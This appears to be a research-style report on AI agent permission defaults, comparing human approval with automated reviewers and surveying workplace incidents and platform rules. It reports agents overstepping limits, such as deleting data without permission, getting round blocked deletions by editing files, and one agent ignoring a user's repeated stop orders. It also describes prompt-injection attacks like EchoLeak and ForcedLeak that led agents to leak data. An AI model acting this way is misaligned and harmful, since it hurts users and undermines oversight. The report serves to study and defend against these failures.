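Researchers outside the two companies have found similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when rushed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files.

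### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

For its main comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

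| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The share that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

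Requiring both auto mode and the tester to approve every command would have helped very little. 110 commands would still have got through, six fewer than with auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they weren't making up for its weaknesses.

Automated review could still lead to more accidents if it encouraged people to use agents much more. In this study, people let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so the number of dangerous attempts would have to rise about 7.8-fold before automated review led to as many failures as human approval.

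The change in default alone seems unlikely to cause an increase that large. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes. If dangerous attempts rose by the same proportion, auto mode would let through 145 instead of 116. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, but that mostly measures how seldom it stops, not how much more it does. Work that people would never have given to a supervised agent, such as research that runs overnight, could add more dangerous attempts.

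The 7.8-fold break-even point also depends on how many dangerous commands people catch. If they caught half, it would fall to 4.5-fold. If they caught 80%, it would fall to 1.8-fold, and an organisation that doubled its use of agents could end up worse off. The calculation also treats every missed command as equally harmful.

Developers working on their own projects may well do better than 13.6%, because Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose from a bad command. People may also be less careful in a study than in real use, as with browser warnings. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so even a distracted developer should have had a fair chance of noticing them.

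### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

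These sessions aren't a random sample. They came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, when auto mode was opt-in, and people who chose it may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If auto mode sessions were 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up the same share of all sessions in both groups.

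In an earlier test, Anthropic's engineers collected 52 real cases from inside the company in which an agent had gone too far. Auto mode caught 83% of them, slightly below the 89% it achieved in the tester study. In the cases it missed, the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite shared history.

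The same test shows that Anthropic let more overeager actions through to reduce interruptions. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

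### Tests against attackers

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review mostly on artificial cases. It denied 90.3% of overeager actions, and 99.3% of attempts to use planted instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. The second figure fell to 90.2% when they included attacks that deleted or altered data, though they thought many of the extra misses weren't serious. They also warned that testers had found ways to mislead Auto-review. They didn't publish a comparison with how people handle the same cases.

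Anthropic brought in two outside companies. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo tried a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes the attacks Anthropic had used to improve it.

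Trajectory Labs ran the test mentioned earlier, in which no planted instruction succeeded against Claude Code. With Auto-review on, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

However, while these results suggest that Anthropic had the more resistant models, they don't show which company had the better reviewer. With all of Claude Code's checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Codex with full access let through 19.03%, and Auto-review prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked.

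The test also had limits that could have affected the comparison. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model. It also replaced both companies' browser tools with its own, which removed any protections built into the originals. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any version of auto mode could catch an instruction to download a harmless-looking package that secretly stole data. Less than three weeks later, the researcher Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that worked in most of a handful of attempts, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. That is too few attempts to give a reliable success rate, but the successes show that zero out of 720 wasn't a guarantee.

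### What independent researchers found

Two academic teams have tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement, and both found much larger gaps. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave it 128 infrastructure tasks soon after its launch. The user's goal in each was clear, but the researchers deliberately left an important detail out of the request, such as which files or servers the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far.

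Part of the problem was that more than a third of the changes were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. An agent that couldn't delete something with the usual command sometimes got the same result by editing a file. Even among the actions it did review, auto mode missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose much harder tasks. They also tested an early version. Still, vague requests are common at work, and a human has an advantage with them because the person who wrote "clean up the old files" knows which files they meant.

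Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, explain why reading a command is often not enough to judge whether it is safe. A developer might ask an agent to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. The usual command for this follows instructions stored in the project, so it could delete only temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. A person or model reviewing only the command can't tell which it will delete.

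In October they reported two tests:

- In 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval at all.
- In 102 tasks where a tool secretly destroyed files, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval.

Auto mode helped only a little, though the test may have understated its value. The agent and the reviewer both ran on other companies' models instead of Claude. The runs without approval also used different software from Claude Code, so the comparison isn't exact.

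Neither team tested people on the same tasks. Their results show that automated review can fail badly, but a tired developer approving one command after another might have done no better.

### Better alternatives to manual approval

People who approve prompts out of habit are an easy standard for automated review to beat. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts show only the raw command on a single line, the least informative design. Anthropic compared auto mode with people using Anthropic's own prompts, not with people who were told in plain words what would happen. Google's redesigned browser warning showed how much a better prompt can help.

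Wu and colleagues propose a different remedy called Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changed and sends the result to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the result, Caper restores the project to its earlier state. Replacing Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper reduced the rate of harm from 14.8% to 10.0% in their first test and from 62.7% to 6.9% in their second, with little added overhead. Wu and colleagues were testing their own invention, but they kept the agent and the reviewing model the same, so this is a fairer comparison than the one with no approval.

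This works well for files because software can restore them. It wouldn't work for an agent that emails customers about late invoices, because an email can't be unsent. A vendor could show the reviewer a draft and a list of recipients, but it would have to send the email to test whether it reaches the wrong customer.

Coding teams could also agree on which actions need a person's approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, found that how much freedom they gave agents depended much more on the developer than on the kind of work. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions. The study recommends letting low-risk actions run automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and never allowing some others. Auto mode already follows parts of this advice, but a model normally decides whether to allow risky actions.

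Willison agrees that automated review is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm than rely on better review.

### Email, payments and private messages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding. The main exception is a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In August, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 attempted actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went further, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

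Yan compared three arrangements:

| | Share of unrequested actions stopped | Approval prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| Model decides which actions to ask about | 53.9% | 10 |
| Person sets rules in advance | about 40% | 10.9 on average |

People did much better here than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the sessions were too short to tire people much. But the tasks also differ in what counts as a failure. For example, most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers would appreciate it.

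In the second arrangement, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people then approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but it would also have stopped three of the eleven actions that the user needed, so the agent would have failed at part of its job. Anthropic faced the same trade-off with its two checks.

Asking less often also didn't make people stricter. This counts against the idea that fewer prompts would fix approval fatigue, though one simulated day can't show how people behave after months of prompts. People who set their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan also didn't test planted instructions, which might have the agent working for somebody else.

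Employees at two of the customers Anthropic chose to advertise auto mode let it approve changes to their own code but want to check what other people will see. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at Garner Health set it not to approve Slack messages or emails because he doesn't like Claude acting on his behalf when he is communicating with another person. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work.

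### Why both companies made the change

Anthropic and OpenAI released their reviewers within about five weeks of each other. That is little time to design and test such a system, so OpenAI had probably started before Anthropic's announcement, although competition may have affected when OpenAI was ready to release. Both companies said that people either approved prompts without thinking or turned them off.

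Their customers also wanted a solution. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer had started building a substitute that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the rest to a person. A monopolist would have heard similar complaints, so the example supports approval fatigue as an explanation for the change.

The companies also had commercial reasons. Anthropic advertised auto mode as a way to leave its newest models running for hours, and an agent that keeps stopping is harder to sell for that purpose. Competition could affect how strict the reviewer is more than whether there is one. Customers notice every time the reviewer wrongly blocks an action, but they rarely see the dangerous actions it misses. A vendor competing for customers therefore has a reason to prefer fewer wrongful blocks, as Anthropic did when it added the slower check.

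But competition also gave Anthropic a reason to publish its safety results. It paid for a test that included OpenAI's product and used the result in its announcement, so it presumably thought customers cared. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a careful vendor may gain little by exposing a rival's weakness, because customers can adjust the rival's settings instead of leaving. This applies less well to Codex, because users can't make its model more resistant to attack by changing a setting.

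Anthropic gave much less evidence when it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. It said it had used its findings from testing Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but that the published data was specifically for Claude Code. Anthropic's guide to Claude in the Chrome browser already lists automatic approval as the default in the side panel for Cowork, its agent for general office work. From Anthropic's figures, an administrator can reasonably estimate how often the reviewer would stop a command that deletes a database, but not how often it would stop a payment reminder to a customer who has already paid.

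## Incidents and surveys from workplaces

The tests of human approval mostly involved coding, so evidence about email, chat and office software comes mainly from workplace incidents and surveys of employers. When an agent causes harm, the vendor's default may have been too permissive, the customer may have loosened a setting, or the product may have had a fault that no setting would have stopped. Many cases involve more than one of these causes, but only a permissive default is strong evidence of how careful the vendor was.

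### Grok Build's uploads

In July 2026, developers found that Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, was copying their files to the company's servers. In one test, it uploaded about 26,000 times as much data as the task needed (5.1 gigabytes instead of 192 kilobytes), according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The uploads included a kind of file where developers often keep passwords.

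SpaceXAI replied that the problem hadn't affected enterprise customers with "zero data retention", meaning the vendor keeps none of their data. Other users could have protected themselves with a privacy command, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* complained that SpaceXAI hadn't told them about it. Musk promised to delete everything the company had received.

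The default was clearly permissive, since a stricter setting existed and people who changed nothing had their files copied. The case also resembles Gabaix and Laibson's hidden ink price, because a developer who heard about the problem could use the command and keep using the product.

### Two flaws that let strangers instruct an agent

Salesforce's Agentforce can process enquiries submitted through a form on a company's website. In 2025 the security company Noma found that a stranger could plant instructions in the form and get the agent to send customer records to an outside address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw, known as ForcedLeak, a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

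Only customers who had enabled the form were at risk, according to SecurityBuzz's *Salesforce Vulnerability Chain Exposes AI Agent Risks*. But collecting sales enquiries is routine, and few administrators would have realised that the form let strangers instruct an agent. The setting for where the agent could send data mattered more. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce's announcement that Agentforce would enforce a list of trusted web addresses. The company had made this change by 8 September and recovered an expired web domain that attackers could have used, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The public learned of the flaw 17 days later. Salesforce therefore tightened a default for all its customers in response to a private warning.

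Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office apps, had a similar flaw called EchoLeak. Copilot could read any email or file that its user could open. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how researchers at Aim Security exploited this by planting instructions in an ordinary-looking email. When the recipient later asked Copilot about company business, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer then caused the recipient's software to send confidential details to an outside server, even though the recipient hadn't clicked on anything.

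Aim reported the flaw early in 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the public heard about it, and said it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

EchoLeak comes closest to being a fault that no setting would have stopped. Microsoft had installed protections against planted instructions, outside links and unapproved websites, and the researchers got past all of them. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, and the employee had only asked a question, so there was no risky action to approve. This is worrying because vendors tend to let agents read widely and to require approval only when the agents write.

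The amount of data at risk still depended on how much Copilot could access. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's fixes reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. A finance team that chose this could miss customers' emails about payment dates, so many administrators will probably let Copilot keep using outside messages.

### Access that the customer granted

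SpaceXAI released another agent, Grok Bot, in August 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes a team of bots that sign in to the user's existing tools and share one cloud computer. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a technology company, connected Grok Bot to his bank account, and it posted his balances in his company's Slack, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (2026).

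This case combines a customer's decision with a permissive default. Mac chose to connect the account, and SpaceXAI chose to have the bots share a computer, which lets each bot access information held by the others. The product also has a safeguard that should have helped. Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026) reports that the bots stop for approval before sending, publishing, paying or deleting. A post in a company channel would seem to require approval, but the software may not have treated it as one of these actions, or somebody may have approved it out of habit. The article, published two weeks after the news of the leak, still describes the bots as sharing one computer.

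Six weeks before the leak became public, Musk had encouraged another user to try Grok Bot with his finances. If it made a mistake, he wrote, "we will make you whole" (Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise* (2026)). In the two-vendor game, a promise like this raises *s*, the vendor's share of the loss, and should make the vendor more careful. But a social media post is a weaker commitment than a contract, and a refund can't undo the disclosure of a bank balance to colleagues.

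In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she repeatedly told it to stop and had to shut it down by hand.

Yue had given the agent access to her mailbox, and its failure to follow her instructions was a separate fault. Typed instructions could protect her emails only if the model followed them, whereas a mailbox connection that didn't allow deletion would have kept the agent from deleting them whatever the model did.

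An approval prompt could have prevented the post about Mac's balances and the loss of Yue's emails if the person had read the prompt. It wouldn't have helped against EchoLeak, and it probably wouldn't have helped much with Grok Build, whose users had no reason to suspect that a small coding task involved gigabytes of uploads. Limits on what an agent can read and where it can send data seem at least as important as approval in these cases.

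### What the 70% figure measures

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents to an October 2026 survey had handed over to AI some decisions or actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. Illumio, which sells software for containing intruders inside company networks, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets.

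That is evidence of change, but it doesn't show how much freedom agents have. An organisation would count whether its AI could now reschedule meetings or pay suppliers. The answer also doesn't show who made the change. A company whose developers moved to auto mode when Anthropic changed the default in August could truthfully say yes, even though it hadn't chosen the change itself.

The wording of these surveys matters a lot. Darktrace, another security company, asked security professionals how much autonomy AI had in their own security operations. Only 14% let it take some corrective actions independently, while 70% required human approval. In Illumio's survey, 32% were comfortable letting AI run security investigations without human review. But investigating is less risky than taking corrective action, and Illumio asked what respondents were comfortable with, not what they did.

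Illumio's figures on oversight are more informative because it asked about the same thing in two ways. 84% of respondents said their organisations could see how AI accessed their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. Respondents apparently judged their own controls more generously when the question was broad.

The survey also suggests that customers are loosening settings themselves. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 56% of respondents would accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. Of these, 47% let AI act autonomously in live systems, or about 26% of the whole sample. Of all respondents, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

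Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz that organisations put off restricting an agent because they don't want to disrupt the work that made it useful. He said they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do. Illumio would benefit from such restrictions, but his account fits Wang and colleagues' finding that permissions only widen.

### How many organisations have had an incident

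Surveys in 2026 gave very different answers to this question, partly because they counted different things:

- 98% had experienced a disruptive incident involving an agent, in a survey by Economist Enterprise of more than 800 decision-makers in nine countries. AAP, the Australian news agency, carried the press release. Rubrik, which supported the survey, sells data security and recovery.
- 95% had encountered "insider risk" from AI agents, in a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix (Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*).
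- 80% had at least one "security or AI-related" incident in a year, in a survey by Kiteworks, which sells data security. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps* (2026) reports the result. On that wording, an ordinary phishing email could count.
- 76% had an AI-related security issue or warning sign in a year, in Illumio's survey.
- 65% had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, in a survey by the research firm EMA (Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

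Illumio's breakdown is more useful than its total. The most common problem, at 35%, was that AI had recommended something that would have created a security risk if followed. That may only show that a person checked the advice and rejected it. Organisations also reported three more serious problems. In 26% of them, an agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval. In 24%, AI had accessed data it shouldn't have, and in 24% it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. These three figures relate most closely to reach and authority, but they don't show whether the vendor's default or the customer's own choice was responsible.

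Most of these sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measured. Zapier has the opposite interest, because it sells tools for automating work, but it reports an equally dramatic number. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* says that 99% of leaders had seen governance or risk reviews delay AI projects. Almost every large organisation will answer yes to a question that counts any delay or any incident.

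Survey results also depend on the seniority of the respondents. Heimdal, a security company, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in Britain and the United States. In the American sample, 29% of senior executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, but only 7% of the mid-level staff managing that risk agreed, according to TechRound. The British gap was smaller, at 18% to 11%. Surveys of senior decision-makers may therefore understate the problem, even when the sponsor would like to emphasise it.

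Some samples also leave out cautious firms. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a research firm surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers. All the office workers had worked with AI in the previous three months.

Two security practitioners, Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, surveyed more than 300 security professionals about how their organisations protected AI. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that respondents relied most often on general security tools they already had, then on features built in by AI and cloud providers, and least often on products made specifically for AI security. The ranking of built-in features makes defaults important, since many customers depend on whatever protection the vendor supplies. However, the respondents volunteered, and people who answer a long survey about AI security probably take it more seriously than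 most.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Organisations can report only the incidents they notice. In a Palo Alto Networks survey, 40% of organisations struggled to retrace what their agents had done (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*). Rubrik's press release reports that two thirds couldn't say what their agents had done five minutes earlier. A company with good records may therefore report more incidents than a careless one because it finds more of them.

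AI developers can miss serious incidents too. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more cases of its AI misbehaving, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them critical but hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. A customer that finds a problem may also prefer not to report it unless a law or contract requires it to.

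Which cases are known also depends on which products outsiders could examine. Grok Build ran on developers' own computers, where an outsider could measure what it uploaded. Security companies studied Copilot and Agentforce, well-known products whose flaws attract attention. A small vendor's agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers is much harder to examine, and its customers may be the only people who see it fail.

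Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show which defaults were more dangerous without a count of the actions each agent took. Suppose an agent with strict defaults causes 20 incidents in a year and an agent with permissive defaults causes 10. If the strict agent took 100 million actions and the permissive one took 10 million, the permissive agent caused five times as many incidents per action. Vendors could count these actions, but none publishes totals for workplace agents together with the harm those agents caused. The measurements Anthropic and OpenAI have released cover samples of coding work.

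### Competition between vendors or between customers

These cases support the view that loose settings make accidents and attacks more damaging, but they provide much less evidence about why the settings were loose. Microsoft and Salesforce are established companies, SpaceXAI was trying to win customers from earlier agents, and OpenClaw is an open-source project. The two clearest cases of permissive defaults both came from SpaceXAI, which fits the prediction that challengers take more risks than leaders. But this is only one company, and it might have been just as careless without competitors.

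Microsoft and Salesforce both fixed their flaws before the public knew about them, but that doesn't settle the question either. Fear of losing customers to a rival could explain the fixes, though a company without rivals would also want to avoid headlines about stolen data.

The survey questions closest to this subject are about pressure to adopt AI. In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90% of organisations said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate them, which the press release attributes to competitive pressure. However, this is competition among the companies that buy agents, not among the vendors that sell them. These buyers may ask for looser settings, as Shavit and colleagues feared, but they would ask the same of a monopoly vendor.

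Better evidence could come from Claude Code's change of default in August, which at first did not apply to Enterprise customers. If Anthropic published the number of harmful actions per million for Enterprise and other customers, before and after the change, researchers could adjust for other differences between the two groups and estimate how the new default affected harmful actions. To learn whether competition caused the change, they would also need to know how Anthropic made the decision.

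## How platform owners control agents' access

When an agent works inside another company's software, the software's owner sets the outer limit on what the agent can read and do. Salesforce decides what Claude Tag can access in Slack, and Microsoft decides what an outside agent can do in Teams. Both companies sell their own agents, so a rule that protects their customers may also hold back a competitor.

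### What an outside agent depends on

An outside agent reaches Slack through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program request data or actions from another. Slack's owner chooses which commands exist and sets rate limits, which cap how often an app may use them. It also reviews apps before listing them in its marketplace and writes the terms that developers must accept.

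Those terms give developers little protection. The 2022 version, published before the current wave of agents, already banned developers from using Slack's APIs to compete with Slack (Slack, 2022). It also let Slack end a developer's access without reason or notice, and capped Slack's liability at $100. As Slack adds its own AI features, a ban on competing with Slack can cover more products even if its wording stays the same.

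### Slack's new terms in 2025

On 29 May 2025, Slack sharply reduced how quickly some apps could read messages. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) sets out different treatment for three kinds of app:

| | Commercial app in Slack's Marketplace | New installation of a commercial app outside it | Customer's own internal app |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests per minute** | No change | 1 | 50 or more |
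| **Messages per request** | No change | Up to 15 | Up to 1,000 |

Suppose an app needs to read a channel with 10,000 messages. A customer's own app could do it with ten requests in less than a minute. A newly installed commercial app outside the Marketplace would need 667 requests over about 11 hours.

Slack changed its terms on the same day. The new terms banned bulk exports of messages, lasting copies or indexes of them, and their use in large language models, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). The last ban does not cover every use. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* forbids developers to train models on messages, but explains how to give messages to a model so it can answer a question.

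Companies that sold search across a customer's applications were affected most. Glean had let customers search their Slack messages alongside their other data. Cyprus Mail (2025) carried a Reuters report that Glean and similar products could no longer store Slack data for long. Dust, which sells AI agents to businesses, had to redesign its Slack connection and seek a Marketplace listing. Dust told customers that a listing wouldn't restore everything, because the Marketplace's rules also prohibited bulk indexing and enterprise search.

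Slack said the two restricted commands could let unvetted apps extract large amounts of sensitive conversation. It also warned that bulk copies could undermine its access controls, such as private channel membership. This risk is real because when an employee leaves a private channel about redundancies, Slack can block their access to its messages at once, but a copy held elsewhere won't reflect the change until it is next updated. Each copy is also another potential target for attackers.

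The objection on competition grounds is that customers should be able to accept this risk. McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that the ban applied even where a customer had given permission. Glean told customers that the terms would lock their data inside Slack and limit Glean's answers to what Slack's own search could find. Slack's search presumably relies on a stored index of messages, which Glean is no longer allowed to build.

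The timing also favours the objection. Slack's replacement was the Real-time Search API, which lets an app search messages without keeping them. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) announced the API on the day of the restrictions, but only for selected partners, and it became generally available almost nine months later. An owner concerned only with security could have opened the safer route before restricting the old one, unless it believed the danger was urgent.

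Slack's treatment of existing installations suggests that the new rate limits weren't so urgent. An earlier version of the notice (Slack, 2025) planned to extend the limits to these installations by 3 March 2026, but Slack later exempted them. An unreviewed app that a company had installed before the change could therefore keep reading data at the old rate. The exemption spared customers some disruption, but it meant the limits didn't apply to many of the apps that worried Slack.

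Slack's current notice exempts internal tools that customers build to process their own messages, contrary to the claim by Zulip (2025), a Slack competitor, that the change effectively stopped customers from building them. Zulip also pointed to a Marketplace guideline that lets Slack reject apps with fewer than ten active workspaces. A start-up may therefore have to find its first ten customers while its product can read only 15 messages a minute, whereas a well-known AI company can expect to reach ten quickly.

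### Claude and ChatGPT inside Slack

Slack gives its largest AI competitors access to its platform. It built its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method for connecting agents to other software, with help from Anthropic, which created the protocol. When Slack (2026) opened the server and the search API to all customers on 17 February, it listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity among more than 50 partners. Use of the server and API had grown 25-fold since their limited release in October 2025.

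Salesforce promoted Claude Tag at its launch. Constantin (2026) relays a report, in *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor*, that some staff saw Claude Tag as a threat to Salesforce's own Slackbot and Agentforce. In August, Slack launched Slack Code, which brings Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and other coding agents into shared channels. Nuñez (2026) notes in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* that it works on any Slack plan, though customers pay separately for the agents. Six days later, Salesforce (2026) announced a wider partnership with Anthropic and said that more Slack integrations would follow.

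Because of network effects, Salesforce can gain from a popular outside agent even if the agent competes with Slackbot. But Slack controls how well these agents work. Its search API matches exact keywords by default, so a search for "revenue" misses a message that mentions only "profit". An agent can search by meaning only if the customer's plan includes Slack AI Search, so its answers may depend on how much the customer pays Slack.

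The API also limits what apps can search. An administrator must approve an app before it can search public channels, and each user must consent before it can search their private messages. A search called from a public channel returns results only from public channels, and one called from a Slack Connect channel returns results only from that channel.

Anthropic withholds workspace search in Slack Connect channels, which closely matches this last rule. Some of the caution in Claude Tag's defaults may therefore come from Slack. If so, comparing agents that work in Slack will understate how much their vendors' own preferences differ.

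### Registering agents and charging for them

On its main platform for customer records, Salesforce has linked security to billing. Digital Matters' *Salesforce Agent Registration* (2026) describes a September help article in which Salesforce said that outside agents would have to register. Each would get its own identity instead of using an employee's, and administrators could give it narrower permissions. Salesforce said registration would make an agent's activity "visible, governable, and billable". Every successful request would use paid credits, at a price Salesforce had not yet set. It isn't clear that the rule will extend to Slack.

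Giving agents separate identities is an improvement. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) describes Agent Identity, a feature that Salesforce announced on 3 December. It can let an agent draft an email but leave a person to send it. A finance team could use this to check every payment reminder before it goes out.

The fees are harder to justify as a safety measure. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* describes registration as a step towards charging for outside agents, and says Salesforce is leading a wider push by software companies to collect such fees. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) adds that more autonomous agents will use credits when they work through Salesforce's MCP server. Charging for each request could even make agents less careful. If an agent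 sends payment reminders to forty customers, checking each customer's latest payment just before sending the reminder would add forty requests to its owner's bill.

### Microsoft, Teams and Agent 365

Slack was once on the other side of this kind of dispute. In July 2020 it complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was tying Teams to its dominant office software. On 12 September 2025 the Commission made a set of commitments by Microsoft legally binding, without imposing a fine or finding that it had broken the law. Microsoft must:

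- sell versions of its office suites without Teams at a lower price
- let competitors of Teams work with certain Microsoft products
- let customers take their Teams data to a competing product.

The last two commitments run for ten years and the rest for seven. The commitments make it easier to replace Teams, but they don't give outside agents the same access to Outlook or Teams that Copilot has. The remedy also took more than five years to reach, while agents' settings can change in weeks.

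Copilot has led to a separate dispute over bundling. In October 2025, after Microsoft added Copilot to its household plans and raised the price, Australia's competition regulator sued the company. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by not telling them clearly that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. The case concerns what Microsoft told consumers, not whether bundling Copilot with workplace software shuts out other agents.

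Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a tool for governing agents, including those of other companies. Microsoft announced it in November 2025 and set a price of $15 per user per month from May 2026. It keeps a register of an organisation's agents, controls what they can access and monitors them for security problems. An administrator could use it to find and disconnect an agent that nobody remembers connecting to the accounts.

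At that price, a company with 100 users would pay $18,000 a year. As with Microsoft's policy for blocking macros, the stricter controls may reach large companies first. Microsoft also sells Agent 365 in a bundle with Copilot, called Microsoft 365 E7. A customer who buys the bundle to govern agents from several vendors has already paid for Copilot, and so has less reason to buy a competing agent. But Microsoft earns money from Agent 365 when customers use competing agents, so it has some reason to support them.

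### Could a platform stop a race to looser defaults?

In the two-vendor game, the vendors can't reach a binding agreement on strict settings by themselves. A platform's rules might help, because requiring strict settings from every vendor would have the same effect as an agreement. The platform may also care more about accidents than either vendor does, since customers who lose data through an agent in Slack may blame Slack.

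A platform that owns one of the agents can earn more by requiring its competitor to be strict while leaving its own agent permissive. If each vendor bears a fifth of the harm it causes, the owner earns 59 and the competitor 35, compared with 50 each when both are strict. Total harm still falls, from 60 when both are permissive to 30. Because an unfair rule can make customers safer in the short run, security is a convincing reason to give even when the owner also wants to exclude a competitor.

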